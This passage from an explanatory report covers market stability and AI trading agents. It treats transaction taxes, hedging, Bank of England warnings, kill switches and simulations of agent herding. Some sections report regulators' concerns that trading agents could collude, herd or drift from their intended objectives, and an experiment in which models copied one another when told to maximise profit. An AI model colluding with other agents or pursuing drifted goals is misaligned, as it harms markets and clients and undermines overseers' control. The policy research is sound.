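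Taxes also discourage traders who correct mispricing. If buying and selling each cost 0.5%, nobody gains by correcting a mispricing of less than 1%. A tax can also thin the market, so each remaining order moves the price further. *Some Effects of Transaction Taxes Under Different Microstructures* (Pellizzari and Westerhoff, 2009) found that a tax was unlikely to reduce volatility in a market where traders' own orders supplied the liquidity, but could do so where specialist dealers supplied plenty of liquidity. Electronic exchanges mostly resemble the first kind of market, so the case for a tax is weaker there.

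### Why more hedging can destabilise prices

*More Hedging Instruments May Destabilize Markets* (Brock, Hommes and Wagener, 2009) shows that financial contracts that let traders insure against losses can make markets less stable when traders disagree and switch towards recently profitable beliefs. The contracts in the model are *Arrow securities*, each of which pays out only if a particular event occurs.

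Traders who can hedge their risk take larger positions, which widens the profit gap between good and bad forecasts and so has the same effect as a higher β. If hedging halved the risk that traders bear in the share market with optimists, pessimists and fundamentalists, the critical β would fall from 37.5 to about 19. A market with a β of 25 would then become unstable, even if every trader used the hedging contracts sensibly. Brock and colleagues found that adding such contracts could also lower average welfare. Whether a fully rational trader could use them to steady the market depended on the other traders, particularly on whether they were biased.

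Limits on borrowing or position size would instead narrow the profit gaps. They would also restrict fundamentalists who want to bet against a bubble, and could prolong the bubble if they restricted fundamentalists more than they restricted trend followers.

### What the Bank of England is considering

In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in June that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. The danger would be greater if their objectives drifted from their original goals or from public policy goals. Trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but Breeden expects this could change quickly. Regulators would then need to know whether each firm uses its models properly and whether the agents' behaviour can be observed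 and contained across the whole system.

The Bank is experimenting with simulations, together with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, to find out which features of agent design cause herding. Breeden suggested that this work could also examine three kinds of protection:

- whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough
- whether agents' objectives could include public-policy goals
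- whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown

These are questions for research, not firm proposals. Breeden said more sophisticated governance "may be needed". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a potential shift towards rules written specifically for AI. In April, Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach.

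Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech titled *Principals and Agents* on 11 November 2026 (Bank of England, *Speeches* feed). He warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Hall had raised similar concerns in a 2024 speech, and Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported his warning that firms' heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong. Later in November 2026, the committee's assessment considered agents at different institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

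The evidence on herding is mixed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models followed their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. But the models began to copy one another when they were instructed to maximise profit and copying was profitable. The experiment only partly tests Breeden's concern, because agents that receive the same trigger can sell together without copying one another.

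Putting public-policy goals into every agent risks overcorrecting prices. If all the agents buy when a price falls below its fundamental value, they may push it above that value, as aggressive correction could in Ross and colleagues' simulated market.

Kill switches need a signal that separates harmful trading from helpful trading, and volatility is not enough. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) compares a market in which agents trade in the direction of the last price move with one in which they trade against it. When the agents' effect on the price is as large as the typical effect of news, stress episodes last an average of 6.3 periods in the first market and 1.2 in the second. The two markets have the same distribution of returns and the same turnover, so a regulator would have to look at how long price moves persist. The model also treats market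 makers as the exact opposite of herd-followers, so a switch that shut down both could remove the traders who were shortening the episode.

### Slower selling or different models?

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) compared several remedies in a simulation of automated wealth management. Each client has an agent that forms a view of 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility is high, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss. The simulation uses real US share returns from 1990 to 2022 and adds the effect of the agents' trades.

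Most clients rely on a few AI providers, so their views are worth only about two independent opinions, however many clients there are. Using more providers might therefore seem the obvious remedy. Kohli tested it alongside changes to how agents trade, in a market where agents managed 5% of the shares. The measure of danger was the five-day fall caused by agents that is exceeded only 1% of the time:

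| Change | Effect on this fall | Effect on clients' risk-adjusted return per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 points (±0.22) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 points (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 points (±0.13) |
| Different risk settings for different agents | −52% (±6) | −0.02 points (±0.28) |
| Cap on agents' trading after heavy flows | −35% (±4) | 0 points (±0.21) |
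| Last three together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 points (±0.34) |

Having more providers did not help because the agents' views mostly moved money between shares, while the dangerous selling came from risk rules that made many agents leave the whole market at once. Random noise left those rules just as similar and increased trading roughly elevenfold, so it cost clients a lot of money and made the falls larger. Private randomness helped the agents choosing servers because it spread out the decision that caused the crowding, which this noise did not do.

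How well each change worked depended on the rule the agents used to sell. Varying the settings cut the fall by 65% when all agents sold in response to volatility, but by a statistically insignificant 8% when they all sold in response to losses. Spreading out trades cut it by 19% under the volatility rule and 34% under the loss rule.

Spreading clients across several providers still protects against some failures. When Kohli gave one provider's agents a false, pessimistic view, prices fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%. The finding that a mix of providers does not prevent market-wide selling depends on the models' views being mainly about which shares to hold. If the models disagreed about whether to own shares at all, using several might matter more.

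The closest thing to a test of staggering is a comparison between AI agents and traditional automated advisers, which review each client once every 21 trading days on staggered dates. The AI agents caused falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large, depending on how much of the market they managed. But the traditional advisers also tolerated larger departures from the target portfolio and did not trade more after big market moves, so staggering may explain only part of the difference.

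The low cost to clients is uncertain too. Under other assumptions, the combined changes altered clients' returns by between −1.03 and +2.73 points a year, and none of these estimates differed clearly from zero. Clients whose agents needed to sell quickly could also have lost money even if the average return did not fall. Kohli notes that the simulation leaves out traders who might anticipate the agents' sales, and selling over five days could give such traders more time to profit. The agents follow fixed risk rules and do not switch to whichever strategy has recently earned most. The results are therefore evidence about synchronised selling, and a market with a high β could respond differently.

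### When switching too little costs more

Ezaki and colleagues' server study also shows what agents lose by failing to move. In the full version, 16 agents each had one job and four rounds to complete it. Server A was down for two rounds, then recovered and could take six jobs per round. Server B could complete two jobs per round throughout. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still showed A as unavailable after it had recovered.

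In a controlled test, 12 agents that had used only B could choose again after A recovered. When they were not told that recovery was possible, they never tried A in 1,152 decisions. Adding a 69-word explanation and a report that dated each server's figures separately led 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents to try A. In one set of unscripted runs, the explanation cut Luna's missed deadlines from 60.9% to 6.8%. Nothing in these agents' information had made A look worth trying, so they did not need a higher β.

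Once agents learned that A was working, slowness was no longer the main problem. All five models tested still left capacity unused, four because nearly every agent rushed to A, and the fifth, Gemini, because it sent too many jobs to the smaller server.

Hiding information from agents can reduce crowding but still leave them worse off. When both servers, A and B, were working normally, Luna agents that saw how many requests each server had received moved together. All 16 chose A, the ten it rejected moved to B, and the eight still waiting returned to A. Without those figures, most rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner. But during a recovery, agents could learn from the same figures that A had completed a job. In one version of the test, Haiku agents missed 19.8% of deadlines when they saw the figures and 74.0% when they did not.

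The harm from slow switching depends on how long an opportunity lasts. Suppose 12 agents are using B and learn that A has recovered with two rounds left. If they all move to A, it completes six jobs in each round, so every job is finished despite the crowding. If only a fifth of the waiting agents can revise their choice in each round, about eight jobs are finished. That rate corrected small imbalances on the two roads in a single day, but it is too slow here.
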